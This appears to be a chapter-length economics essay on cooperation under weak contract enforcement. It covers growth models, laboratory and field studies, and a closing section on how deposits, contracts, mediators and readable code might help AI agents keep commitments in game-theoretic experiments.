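With legal protection, the investor kept every prize. Without it, a second player joined in. If both cooperated, they shared the prize equally. If only one defected, the defector took all of it, and if both defected, neither got anything.

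Suppose that a breach ends cooperation for ever, and let p be the chance of a prize in each round and π its size. After a prize appears, sharing is worth half of it now plus half of every expected later prize. Sharing is therefore safe from defection if

½π + [0.85/(1 − 0.85)] × p × ½π ≥ π, or equivalently p ≥ 0.176.

The size of the prize cancels out, as the size of the forest did in the linear model. But the chance of a prize matters, because it determines how much future cooperation a defector gives up.

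Prizes were worth 8 tokens in one version of the experiment and 16 in the other, but the larger prizes appeared half as often, so the average return was the same. The table gives the chances of a prize and the investor's expected profit in tokens.

| Tokens invested | Chance of a prize of 8 | Chance of a prize of 16 | Profit if the investor keeps everything | Profit if the players share every prize |
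|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 12.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 40% | 20% | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 50% | 25% | 11.7 | 0.3 |

With legal protection, investing 1 token is best in both versions. Without protection, investing 1 token still supports cooperation when the prizes are small and frequent. When they are large and rare, the 15 percent chance is too low, so the investor has to invest at least 6 tokens to make sharing safe. Weak enforcement can therefore lead to too much investment as well as too little.

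The forest gives the opposite result because leaving more timber standing also increases what a raider can seize at once. In the experiment, investing more made future prizes more frequent without enlarging the current one. A partnership may therefore find it easier to protect investments that bring many small returns than ones that accumulate in one large stock. Benoît and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the success of Red Hat, a software company whose heavy investment in research produced a steady stream of small improvements, although anyone could copy its main product.

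The experiment involved 132 participants and 1,756 games. As predicted, unprotected investors were less likely to invest 1 token when prizes were large and rare. Some invested nothing instead, while others invested all 11 tokens. After an investment of 1, the second player also seemed more likely to defect when prizes were large, but this difference is statistically clear only after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

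Benoît and colleagues also found slightly higher average investment without legal protection than with it. This comparison is weaker evidence. With protection, the investor's expected profit differed by less than one token (5 cents) among the three positive investments, so participants had little reason to choose carefully. The groups also differed, with students playing 88 percent of the games in one of the protected versions and 31 percent in the other.

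### When the stock carries over

The closest laboratory counterpart to the forest is a stock that players build up over many periods. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016), groups of three or five players received an income every period and divided it between their own consumption and a shared stock. Everyone benefited from the stock, which never wore out. Players could also take units out of the stock and consume them in the reversible version of the experiment, but not in the irreversible version.

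Suppose, for example, that a stock of g gives each player a benefit of 2√g per period, a unit of consumption is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.75. One more unit in the stock then adds 1/√g to each player's benefit in every period. The table compares the first-best with the Markov equilibria.

| | Three players | Five players |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-best stock | 144 | 400 |
| Markov equilibrium, irreversible | 16 | 16 |
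| Markov equilibrium, reversible | 1.8 | 1.4 |

In the first-best, the players invest until the last unit's benefit to the whole group equals its cost. In the irreversible Markov equilibrium, they stop when its benefit to the contributor alone equals its cost. They invest even less in the reversible case, because when one player adds to the stock, the others soon take more out. The contributor enjoys the extra unit for one period and then recovers only a third or a fifth of it.

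But the players need not follow a Markov equilibrium. Battaglini and colleagues show that players in the reversible version can sustain the first-best if they respond to a breach by investing less afterwards, but that this fails in the irreversible version because nobody can withdraw what is already in the stock. The stock should therefore be larger when players can take units out if groups find the best equilibrium, and smaller if they play the Markov equilibrium.

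The results favoured the Markov equilibrium. Groups accumulated much more when they couldn't take anything out of the stock. An earlier version of the paper, *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016), reported a difference of an order of magnitude. Whether or not groups could make withdrawals, the stock grew too slowly and stayed below the first-best.

The groups did somewhat better than the Markov prediction along the way. In the reversible version, they invested more than predicted at first, then withdrew units until the stock was very close to the predicted level. In the irreversible version, they could not undo their early investments and kept adding a little, so the stock ended up significantly above the prediction.

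Battaglini and colleagues tested whether players were using threats by running a one-period version of the reversible game. They replaced later periods with a payment equal to the stock's value in the Markov equilibrium, so players could not reward or punish each other later. At many stock levels, average contributions were the same as in the full game. This suggests threats had little effect on investment, although there were some signs in the full experiment that past behavior mattered.

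Other experiments also suggest that people find it hard to use threats when the game changes over time. In *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game*, Vespa (2020) studied players who shared a resource and could have sustained efficient use by responding to each other's past choices. The players had difficulty cooperating, and their most common behavior was consistent with a Markov equilibrium, though this behavior became less common as the gains from cooperation increased. Battaglini and colleagues note that players in Vespa's experiments seemed able to cooperate when they had two actions to choose from, but not three.

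Short-sightedness doesn't seem to be the main reason. In *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson compared games in which today's choices determined tomorrow's situation with games in which chance determined it. Participants readily took the difference into account. In a working paper, Vespa and Wilson also found that most participants cooperated efficiently when each player's choice strongly affected both the other's present payoff and the future state of the game. When either effect was missing, or when choices could lead to more states, participants more often responded only to the state. A growing stock passes through many sizes, so it may be one of the harder settings for cooperation.

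In the numerical example of the linear forest, the consumption-equivalent loss was 0.36 percent under the second-best, which is the best plan safe from defection, but 10.7 percent in the Markov equilibrium. Partners who behave like the participants in these experiments would therefore value a reliable court about 30 times as much as partners who find the second-best plan.

Some groups do better. In *An Experimental Study of a Common Property Renewable Resource Game*, pairs harvested a resource that grew back continuously. Different pairs settled at different stocks, and simple rules of thumb led to stocks similar to those in the best equilibrium. How aggressively participants harvested depended on the initial stock, so the researchers suggest starting with a healthy resource.

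Fast regrowth alone may not be enough to preserve a shared resource. In the model of *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, players preserve the resource indefinitely if it grows back fast enough and deplete it otherwise. This resembles the Olson case, where a forest was safe only if it grew by enough per tonne. In the laboratory, groups preserved the resource only if it grew back fast and enough members were willing to follow a costly rule. The researchers had measured this willingness before the game began.

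A 2017 experiment by Simon Gächter and colleagues comes closer to modelling growth without a fixed limit. Each participant's income in one period became their endowment for the next, so groups that contributed more had more to contribute later. Contributions rose over time, even when participants couldn't punish each other. This shows that groups can grow without enforcement, but the rise in contributions doesn't show that they became more cooperative, because they also had more to give.

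### Firms that cannot rely on courts

In the field, researchers rarely know how much a partner values a relationship. In a 2015 study of Kenyan rose exporters, who could sell either to regular foreign buyers or at auction, Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria estimated a lower limit on this value from the extra auction revenue that exporters passed up. Suppose an exporter has promised a buyer 10,000 roses at 20 cents each and the auction price rises to 25 cents. An exporter who still delivers to the buyer gives up $500, so the incentive constraint implies that the future relationship is worth at least that much to the exporter.

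Macchiavello and Morjaria found that older relationships between Kenyan exporters and their buyers were more valuable. They then studied the violence after Kenya's December 2007 election, which left some exporters unable to serve all their buyers. Exporters were most reliable towards buyers they had known for a moderate time, and less reliable towards the newest and oldest. New relationships had little value to protect, while in old ones the buyer already knew enough about the exporter to overlook a missed delivery. A model based only on punishing breaches would not explain this pattern, because it leaves out what buyers learn about exporters.

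The rose study shows that firms can sustain valuable cooperation without courts, but not how much more they would have produced with courts. A 2021 study by the same two economists comes closer to measuring production. Coffee farmers in Rwanda and the mills that process their harvest make promises that courts do not enforce, such as a loan before the harvest in return for coffee later. When another mill is nearby, farmers have more to gain by taking the loan and selling their coffee elsewhere.

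Macchiavello and Morjaria studied how competition between coffee mills affects their agreements with farmers. Because more mills might open where farmers are more productive, they used an engineering model of where mills could best operate to isolate differences in competition. Mills with more competition relied less on promises between mills and farmers and performed worse. An additional competitor also reduced the total amount of coffee farmers supplied to mills. It left farmers worse off, although competition normally helps sellers, because a better outside option weakened the agreements on which production depended.

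In a 2019 study of the international coffee market, Arthur Blouin and Macchiavello measured the temptation to default more directly. Mills often agree to sell their coffee at a fixed price before the harvest. If the market price then rises unexpectedly, a mill gains by breaking the contract and selling to someone else. Unexpected price rises increased defaults on fixed-price contracts, but not on contracts whose price moved with the market.

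This comparison helps rule out other explanations, because a rise in the coffee price makes mills richer and so should not prevent them from delivering. Blouin and Macchiavello also looked at price rises that came too late to affect production. From observed contracts, they estimate that about half of all defaults were strategic, meaning the mill could have delivered but chose not to. They also use a calibrated model of how lenders and buyers respond to this risk to estimate that the possibility of strategic default reduces output by an average of 15.8 percent.

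Johannes Boehm and Ezra Oberfield studied courts directly in a 2020 article on Indian manufacturing. Some industries need inputs made specially for one customer, and the supplier depends heavily on the contract. In states with slower courts, factories in these industries spent a smaller share of their costs on purchased inputs and appeared to do more of the work themselves. Boehm and Oberfield measured these differences, then used a model to calculate that the distortions noticeably lower productivity across the economy. Slow courts make factories choose worse ways of producing even if no partner can seize a growing stock, so this mechanism differs from the one in the forest.

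Some communities manage without the state. Benoît and colleagues quote the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who reported that irrigation systems run by farmers tended to grow more rice and stay in better repair than those run by governments. But farmers may have kept control mainly where cooperation was already easy, so handing other systems over to farmers might not have the same effect.

Roderick Duncan (2006) found that governments were much more likely to expropriate mines when prices were high. This fits the theory that a bigger prize increases the temptation to defect. But under the models' safe plans, no one defects. Real governments may do so because a price boom tempts them more than the original agreement allowed for.

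### Weak enforcement across countries

If commitment problems hold growth down, we might expect countries with weaker enforcement to grow more slowly. *Aggregate Consequences of Limited Contract Enforceability* (Cooley, Marimon and Quadrini, 2004) compares an index of how well contracts are honoured in 44 countries with how much their economic growth fluctuates, not with how fast they grow. The correlation between enforcement and the size of the fluctuations was −0.57. A regression that takes income per person into account implies that in a country with an index of 3 instead of 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, the standard deviation of growth is about 1.1 percentage points lower.

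Two countries can have the same average growth and very different fluctuations, so this result doesn't show whether weak enforcement slows growth. A correlation between weak enforcement and low average growth wouldn't show this either, because countries that grow quickly can afford better courts, and a civil war or a corrupt government can damage both the courts and the economy. Even if weak courts do slow growth, they may do so by distorting how factories buy their inputs, as in India, rather than by leading partners to limit a stock to keep each other from seizing it.

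The theory does not predict a simple relationship between enforcement and investment. A stronger court makes no difference to partners who are already patient enough to sustain the best possible outcome. In Benoît and colleagues' experiment, the need to make cooperation safe could even raise investment. A country may also have few expropriations because investors have built little there worth taking, so we cannot measure the problem by counting breaches.

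A convincing test would need a change that made defecting more tempting without affecting the return on investment in any other way. The unexpected rises in the coffee price come close to being such a change for studying default. To study growth, researchers would also have to follow the parties long enough to see their investment respond.

### Argentina's missing capital

Another approach is to build a model of one country, choose its parameters to fit the data, and calculate what would have happened with perfect enforcement. *Exploring The Role of Limited Commitment Constraints in Argentina's "Missing Capital"* (Kapička, Kydland and Zarazaga, 2020) does this for Argentina. Productivity there grew rapidly in the 1990s and the mid-2000s, and international interest rates were low, so investment should have been attractive. Yet the capital stock hardly grew relative to its long-run trend.

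In the model, Argentina can stop repaying foreign lenders at any time, but if it does, it can never borrow again. Default is most tempting when the country has a lot of capital and productivity is high. Lenders therefore hold back in good times, when investment would otherwise rise most. In bad times, they have little reason to invest anyway, so the commitment problem hardly matters. This would explain why capital fell quickly in the 1980s but did not recover when productivity did.

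Low interest rates can make the problem worse. They encourage the country to consume more now and less later, which reduces its future reward for honouring its debts. Lenders may then have to finance less capital to keep the country from defaulting, even though lending has become cheaper.

Kapička and colleagues calculate that limited commitment accounts for 50 to 85 percent of the missing capital. Without limited commitment, the capital stock would have been about 40 percent higher on average between 1991 and 2008, and real wages about 13 percent higher. Because wages are a fixed share of output in the model, output would also have been about 13 percent higher.

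This is mostly a loss in the level of output, not in its long-run growth rate, which is fixed in the model. If a gap of 13 percent opened evenly over 17 years, annual growth would be about 0.7 percentage points lower during that time and the same afterwards. Argentina would also gain less from perfect enforcement than the increase in output, because foreign lenders would expect a return on the extra capital.

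These effects are computed in a model and depend on what happens after a default. Permanent exclusion from foreign borrowing is too harsh an assumption, since Argentina defaulted in the early 1980s and could borrow abroad again in the 1990s. With a milder punishment, the temptation to default would be stronger and lenders would hold back even more. But Kapička and colleagues also assume that default causes no direct damage to the economy, which makes it more tempting than it may really be. They cite a 2013 study by Viktor Tsyrennikov, which found that limited commitment has little effect once lenders also face moral hazard. They suspect that this result depends on his assumption that capital lasts for only one period.

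Cooley and colleagues assume instead that an entrepreneur who defaults can start a new project with another lender. Better technology makes new projects more valuable, so existing lenders have to offer entrepreneurs a larger stake to keep them. The larger stake gives entrepreneurs less reason to run off with the capital, so lenders can trust them with more of it, and investment booms. Weak enforcement therefore makes investment respond more strongly to good news in this model, but less strongly in the model of Argentina.

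## What can contracts, deposits and readable code do for AI agents?

People and firms have few ways to bind themselves when no court will enforce their promises. AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf with little supervision, may have more. They can leave money with an intermediary, sign contracts that software carries out automatically, or show each other the code that will make their decisions. Each device changes a different part of the incentive constraint and works only if the agents can rely on someone or something else.

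We can compare the devices in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets −1. If everyone knows which round is the last, defection in that round can't be deterred by the threat of punishment in later ones. The table shows what a player gets in that round if the other follows the plan.

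| Device | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting | What the players rely on |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | Nothing |
| Deposit of 3, which a defector loses | 7, including the refund | 6 | Whoever holds the deposits |
| Contract that makes a lone defector pay the other 3 | 4 | 3 | Whoever judges the case and collects |
| Mediator who plays for everyone who signs up | 4 | 0 | The mediator |
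| Programs that read each other's code | 4 | 0 | The displayed code being the code that runs |

With a deposit or a contract, a player can still defect against a cooperator but loses money by doing so. The mediator and the programs cooperate only with players who do the same, so a defector never gets the payoff of 6.

### Deposits

*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) studies games with a known last round, where backward reasoning normally rules out cooperation. After each round, every player can pay a fixed sum to a neutral intermediary. When the game ends, the intermediary returns the deposits to everyone except the first player who defected or skipped a payment. After either breach, the players also stop cooperating for the rest of the game.

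Nobody has to promise to pay, so paying must be worthwhile at every date. The incentive constraint becomes

remaining cooperative payoffs − deposits still to pay + refund ≥ best payoff from defecting now + later payoffs under punishment,

with everything discounted to the date of the decision. In the last round of our example, this is 4 + refund ≥ 6, so each player needs a stake of at least 2. Salizzoni and colleagues show that no smaller stake can work in a prisoner's dilemma than the gain from defecting once, whatever the discount factor and however long the game.

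Suppose that the players have a discount factor of 0.9 and play ten rounds. Without deposits, self-interested players would defect throughout and get nothing. With deposits, each can pay 2 after the ninth round and get it back after the tenth. Cooperating in the ninth round is then worth

4 − 2 + 0.9 × (4 + 2) = 7.4,

compared with 6 for defecting. The only cost is having to wait one round for the 2, which amounts to about 0.3 percent of the value of ten rounds of cooperation.

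Players with a discount factor of 0.5 can't leave the payment so late. Cooperating in the ninth round would be worth only 5 to them, so they would rather defect than pay. They have to spread the stake and pay 1 after each of the two rounds before the last. In a three-round game, they lose 14 percent of the value of cooperation this way and are barely willing to take part.

The general proof uses an even simpler scheme, with the same small payment d in every round. Because players discount the future, the total present value of these payments never exceeds d/(1 − δ), while the stake grows to dT after T rounds. With δ = 0.9, a payment of 0.1 per round costs at most 1 in present value and builds a stake of 2 in twenty rounds. Collecting the money later costs less in present value. In most of the prisoner's dilemmas that Salizzoni and colleagues took from earlier research, two or three rounds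 are enough to make cooperation safe.

Deposits of this kind don't help players whose discount factor δ is below 1/3, the threshold for cooperation in the endless version of our game. These players would defect in the first round, before the first payment is made, so they would have to post a stake before playing. With δ = 0.25 and two rounds, each would need to post 4, and waiting for the refund would cost 3 of the 5 that cooperation is worth. If the intermediary instead returned a stake of 2 right after each round, the wait would cost almost nothing.

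The stake also has to keep up with whatever a defector can seize. Suppose that two partners will share a forest of 1,000 tonnes for two more periods, value every tonne equally and have a discount factor of 0.9. Uncut trees grow by half between the periods. If both wait, each gets 750 tonnes next period, worth 675 today, while a raider gets 1,000 tonnes at once. A stake S that comes back next period makes waiting safe if

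675 + 0.9S ≥ 1,000.

Each partner therefore has to deposit the value of at least 361 tonnes, or twice that if the forest is twice as large. Partners who own nothing but the forest would have to cut trees to raise the deposit, and the stored timber would no longer grow.

Salizzoni and colleagues sketch how their argument extends to a shared resource that grows back, up to a fixed limit. The extension depends on an upper bound on what a player can gain by defecting. If a forest grows without limit, that gain has no upper bound, so no fixed deposit can protect the forest forever.

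The intermediary must see what each player does, hold the money safely and follow a refund rule that it announced in advance. Salizzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme moves the need for commitment from the players to the intermediary. They suggest that a smart contract, a program that holds funds and releases them under fixed conditions, could serve as the intermediary. But the program can only act on the information it receives. With the noisy signal from the earlier example, the stake for one round would have to be 5 instead of 2, and innocent players would sometimes lose it.

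Larger deposits can replace harsh punishments. Salizzoni and colleagues consider eight players who contribute to a common pot. After a breach, all of them could stop contributing, which hurts everyone, or some of the innocent players could continue, which lets the defector keep benefiting from their contributions. The more players continue, the larger the deposit needed to deter a breach. In the linear forest, partners with only a mild punishment had to cut more trees to be safe from each other, but with deposits they could put up more money instead.

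### Contracts and mediators

In our prisoner's dilemma, if a contract requires a lone defector to pay the other player slightly more than 2, cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 4 and defecting slightly less than 4. Against a defector, cooperating earns slightly more than 1 and defecting earns 0. The contract works even in a single round and for players who care nothing about the future, and in equilibrium nobody pays. But an enforcer can collect only from a defector who still has something to take, whereas an intermediary who collects deposits beforehand already holds the defector's deposit.

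*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares contracts with other devices for AI agents. It cites Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed in 2005 that players cannot reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each can only commit to payments unilaterally. In other versions, the contract takes effect only if the players accept it.

A mediator needs no payments. Each player can either act alone or let the mediator decide for them, under rules everyone knows in advance. If both players use the mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. When the other player uses the mediator, a player gets 4 by using it too and at most 0 by acting alone. Even if the other player refuses, a player who uses the mediator never does worse than one who acts alone and defects. The drawback is that both players give up control of their actions.

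Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can each support any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Repetition can do the same if another round is likely enough, and so can a reputation system that shows players their new partners' records. However, everyone defecting is still an equilibrium with any of these devices in the social dilemmas they study, so the proofs show that agents can cooperate but not whether they will.

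### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses the player's action. The simplest useful program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 4. If a player submits anything else against it, the program defects and that player gets at most 0.

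Readable programs let partners respond to a defection in the same round, whereas in an ordinary repeated game the defector gains for one round before the others respond. Patience therefore no longer matters. In the original linear forest example, raiding was worth 1.780 and staying with the first-best plan was worth 1.752. If each partner could read the other's cutting plan in time and grab timber as well, a raider would get only half the forest, worth 1.414. First-best growth would then be safe at any discount factor, because growing the forest together is always at least as good for the partners as splitting all the timber at once.

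Comparing programs' text is fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which Mihaly Barasz and colleagues proposed in 2014. FairBot cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

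Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each does so only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make P true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove P, and both FairBots cooperate. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate.

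Lin and colleagues note that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Reading a modern AI system is even harder, because a neural network stores its behavior in millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret. They therefore have agents write their strategies as ordinary source code and use large language models to interpret it. They tested this on coordination games and a foraging task, where the main difficulty is acting together, so the tests provide little evidence on whether readable code can stop an agent that would gain by defecting.

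### Comparing the devices with real models

Tewolde and colleagues tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played a prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and joint interests conflict. Every combination of models played each game three times, except under reputation, where partners changed every round. The experimenters told each model to maximize its own points.

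With repetition and reputation, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, and players saw the last three rounds. With mediators and contracts, each model first proposed a mediator or contract. The models then voted, and the winning proposal applied to all of them.

The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0 percent (everyone defects) to 100 percent (everyone cooperates). For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to better-performing models, which made those models more common.

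| Device | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' earlier partners | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a device, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the others exploited it, so switching removed the most cooperative model. With a device, models lost points when they used it poorly, so switching had the opposite effect. The last column may be too optimistic because it covers only the same six models in new proportions. New models trained to exploit the others might behave differently.

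Weak incentives can't explain the differences between the devices. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection, so a trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 1/2. The actual probability was 0.8, yet repetition achieved only 59 percent across the four games. As in the experiments with people, players often failed to find a good plan that was available and safe. The ranking of repetition and mediators is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

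The theory doesn't explain some of the results with reputation. Models cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, and also when the game was less likely to continue. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly.

Contracts worked well partly because one good proposal was enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other player did, and 94 percent did so in the game about contributing to a common pot. Once a contract won the vote, the players nearly always accepted it. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to hand their decisions to the winning mediator, which explains much of the difference between contracts and mediators.

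The contracts divided the gains unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning received 114 percent of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude received 56 percent. These scores include payments between players, so a model that negotiated well could earn more than it would if everyone simply cooperated.

### Promises that come due later

In these games, both sides of a bargain act at the same time. In many agreements, though, one side has to do its part first and trust the other to do its part later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a board game. Two players cross a grid of red and blue squares, and to enter a square a player must give up a chip of the same color. Each player starts with two green chips, and the rest of their chips are all red for one player and all blue for the other. A player who reaches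 the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

Two players can each promise to pay for some of the other's later moves, but nothing forces either to keep the promise. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and several Llama and Qwen models, each played 80 boards against a copy of themselves. On average, they failed to deliver 32 percent of the promised payments, with rates from 1 percent for Haiku to 94 percent for the smaller Qwen model. Some failures were not deliberate, because a player could run out of chips.

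Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the agreement into short code that listed who would pay for which square. The game made these payments automatically, and a player who could not pay lost all their points. In a second version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and the other model decided at each move whether the contract applied.

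With contracts in code, the players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract. Both players reached the goal in 46 percent of games with a contract in ordinary language, 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with a contract in code.

Both kinds of contract gave each player help with about 1.3 squares on average, but each player needed help with two, so they still had to trade during the game. Players with a contract in ordinary language agreed to only half as many further trades as players with the other kind, and when they refused one, they usually argued that the contract already covered what they needed. An incomplete contract can therefore reduce cooperation by discouraging the informal deals that would have filled its gaps. This resembles the case of the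 employer whose bonus scheme destroyed trust, except that the employer had a real incentive to break a promise, while these players seem to have misjudged their contract.

On half the boards, one player could reach the goal alone and score 70 points. The pair could score 140 together, so there was plenty to share. Contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but brought the stronger player no significant gain. A stronger player who expected this would have little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to find contracts that benefited both sides and settled for balanced ones.

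The players met only once, so a broken promise could not affect later games. GPT-4.1 played every board five times, but the other models played each board only once with each kind of contract, so the results for individual models are less certain than the averages.

### Following a plan for many rounds

Agents without a contract have to work out for themselves that defecting today will cost them later. Kang tested whether a small language model, Qwen 3.5-27B, could do this in five repeated games against a copy of itself. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued after every round with probability 0.75. This is higher than the minimum that Kang calculated for cooperation in each game:

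| Game | Lowest continuation probability that supports cooperation |
|---|---:|
| Coordinating on one of two options | 0 |
| Two firms taking turns to run promotions | 0.16 |
| Seller choosing quality, buyer choosing whether to buy | 0.25 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.40 |
| Helper and a recipient who may shirk | 0.50 |

The 0.40 threshold comes from the formula in the first section. Cooperation yields 3 per round, defecting alone yields 5 and mutual defection yields 0, so the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 0). The formula assumes permanent punishment, but the plan in the experiment was to retaliate for three rounds after a breach and then forgive it.

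To choose an action, the model answered directly, predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it, or used a planning procedure. The planner estimated which strategy the opponent was following, simulated how different strategies would do against that one over many rounds, and chose the best.

Kang described a cooperative plan in the prompt and told the model to expect the opponent to follow it. Near round 200, agents with the planning procedure followed the plan at least 99.5 percent of the time in every game. Agents using the other two methods never did, and settled on actions that made sense for a single round, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations, those with the planning procedure followed the plan 73 to 79 percent of the time, and the others at most 15 percent.

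The thresholds alone therefore didn't predict behavior. All three kinds of agent faced incentives strong enough for cooperation, but only those that compared whole strategies responded to them. The prompt named the cooperative plan, so the experiment tested whether agents could carry it out. They might have done worse if they had needed to find it themselves.

### What fixed stakes leave out

None of these experiments can measure a growth gap, because the payoffs in the repeated games stay the same from round to round and the players in the board game start with a fixed number of chips. The central difficulty in the forest is that cooperating well makes defection more tempting, and that can't happen in these games.

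GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closer. In one of its settings, five language-model agents fish from a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. Most of the models tested at the time exhausted the stock. Today's models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of what they would do. GovSim also starts with a full lake, so the best its agents can do is keep the stock from shrinking.

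To measure a growth gap, experimenters could give agents the linear forest, with rewards that rise with the square root of the timber they take. If uncut trees grow by a factor of 3.3 and the game continues each time with probability 0.325, the earlier calculations show that each agent takes 33 percent of the timber under the first-best plan, 35 percent under the second-best and 45 percent in the Markov equilibrium. The experimenters could then add a contract or a mediator and measure how much growth it restores. They would need many games, because the average game would last only about one and a half rounds, and small errors could hide the two-point difference between the first-best and second-best plans.

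### Will AI agents find commitment easier?

In a 2023 research agenda, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld argued that AI agents differ from the players in traditional game theory in ways that create both problems and opportunities for cooperation. Readable code is the clearest opportunity, since it could make even one-time cooperation safe.

If two exact copies of a program receive the same information and always make the same choice, neither can defect alone. Either both get 4 or both get 0, so an agent that knows this should cooperate. In the experiments, current models showed little sign of doing so by themselves. In the board game, copies broke about a third of their promises to each other, and in Kang's games, copies without the planning procedure settled on mutual defection. Copies may also receive different instructions from different owners, or make different choices because language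 models pick their words partly at random.

Readable code protects an agent only if the code it reads is the code that runs. An owner who displays a cooperative program and runs a different one gets 6, while the other player gets −1. The owner could also replace the program after the partners have invested. Rereading the program before every decision would help only if someone can confirm which version is running, so the agents still have to trust whoever operates or inspects the computer.

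Wyse and colleagues see a different obstacle, which is that people can easily start and stop AI agents. An agent that exists for one task may have no stable reputation to protect. In the incentive constraint, a high chance of ending soon has the same effect as a low discount factor. The problem is smaller if the agent acts for an owner who will remain to bear the consequences. An owner could escape a bad reputation by starting a new agent under a new name, but would lose any deposit the old agent had made and have to pay another.

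Even agents who can commit perfectly may disagree about what to commit to. As Lin and colleagues explain, programs that read each other can support any feasible division of the gains that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Suppose two owners each submit a program that cooperates only if it gets 60 percent of the gains. The demands add up to 120 percent, so the programs don't cooperate and both owners end up with nothing. The chance to commit first makes this worse, because each owner gains by fixing a demand before the other does. The partners who each held out for the larger share of the forest had the same problem, and better enforcement doesn't solve it.

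Tewolde and colleagues largely avoided the problem by having the models vote on one contract or mediator and breaking ties at random. This may be one reason contracts did so well. Agents that meet outside an experiment would first have to agree on how to choose one.
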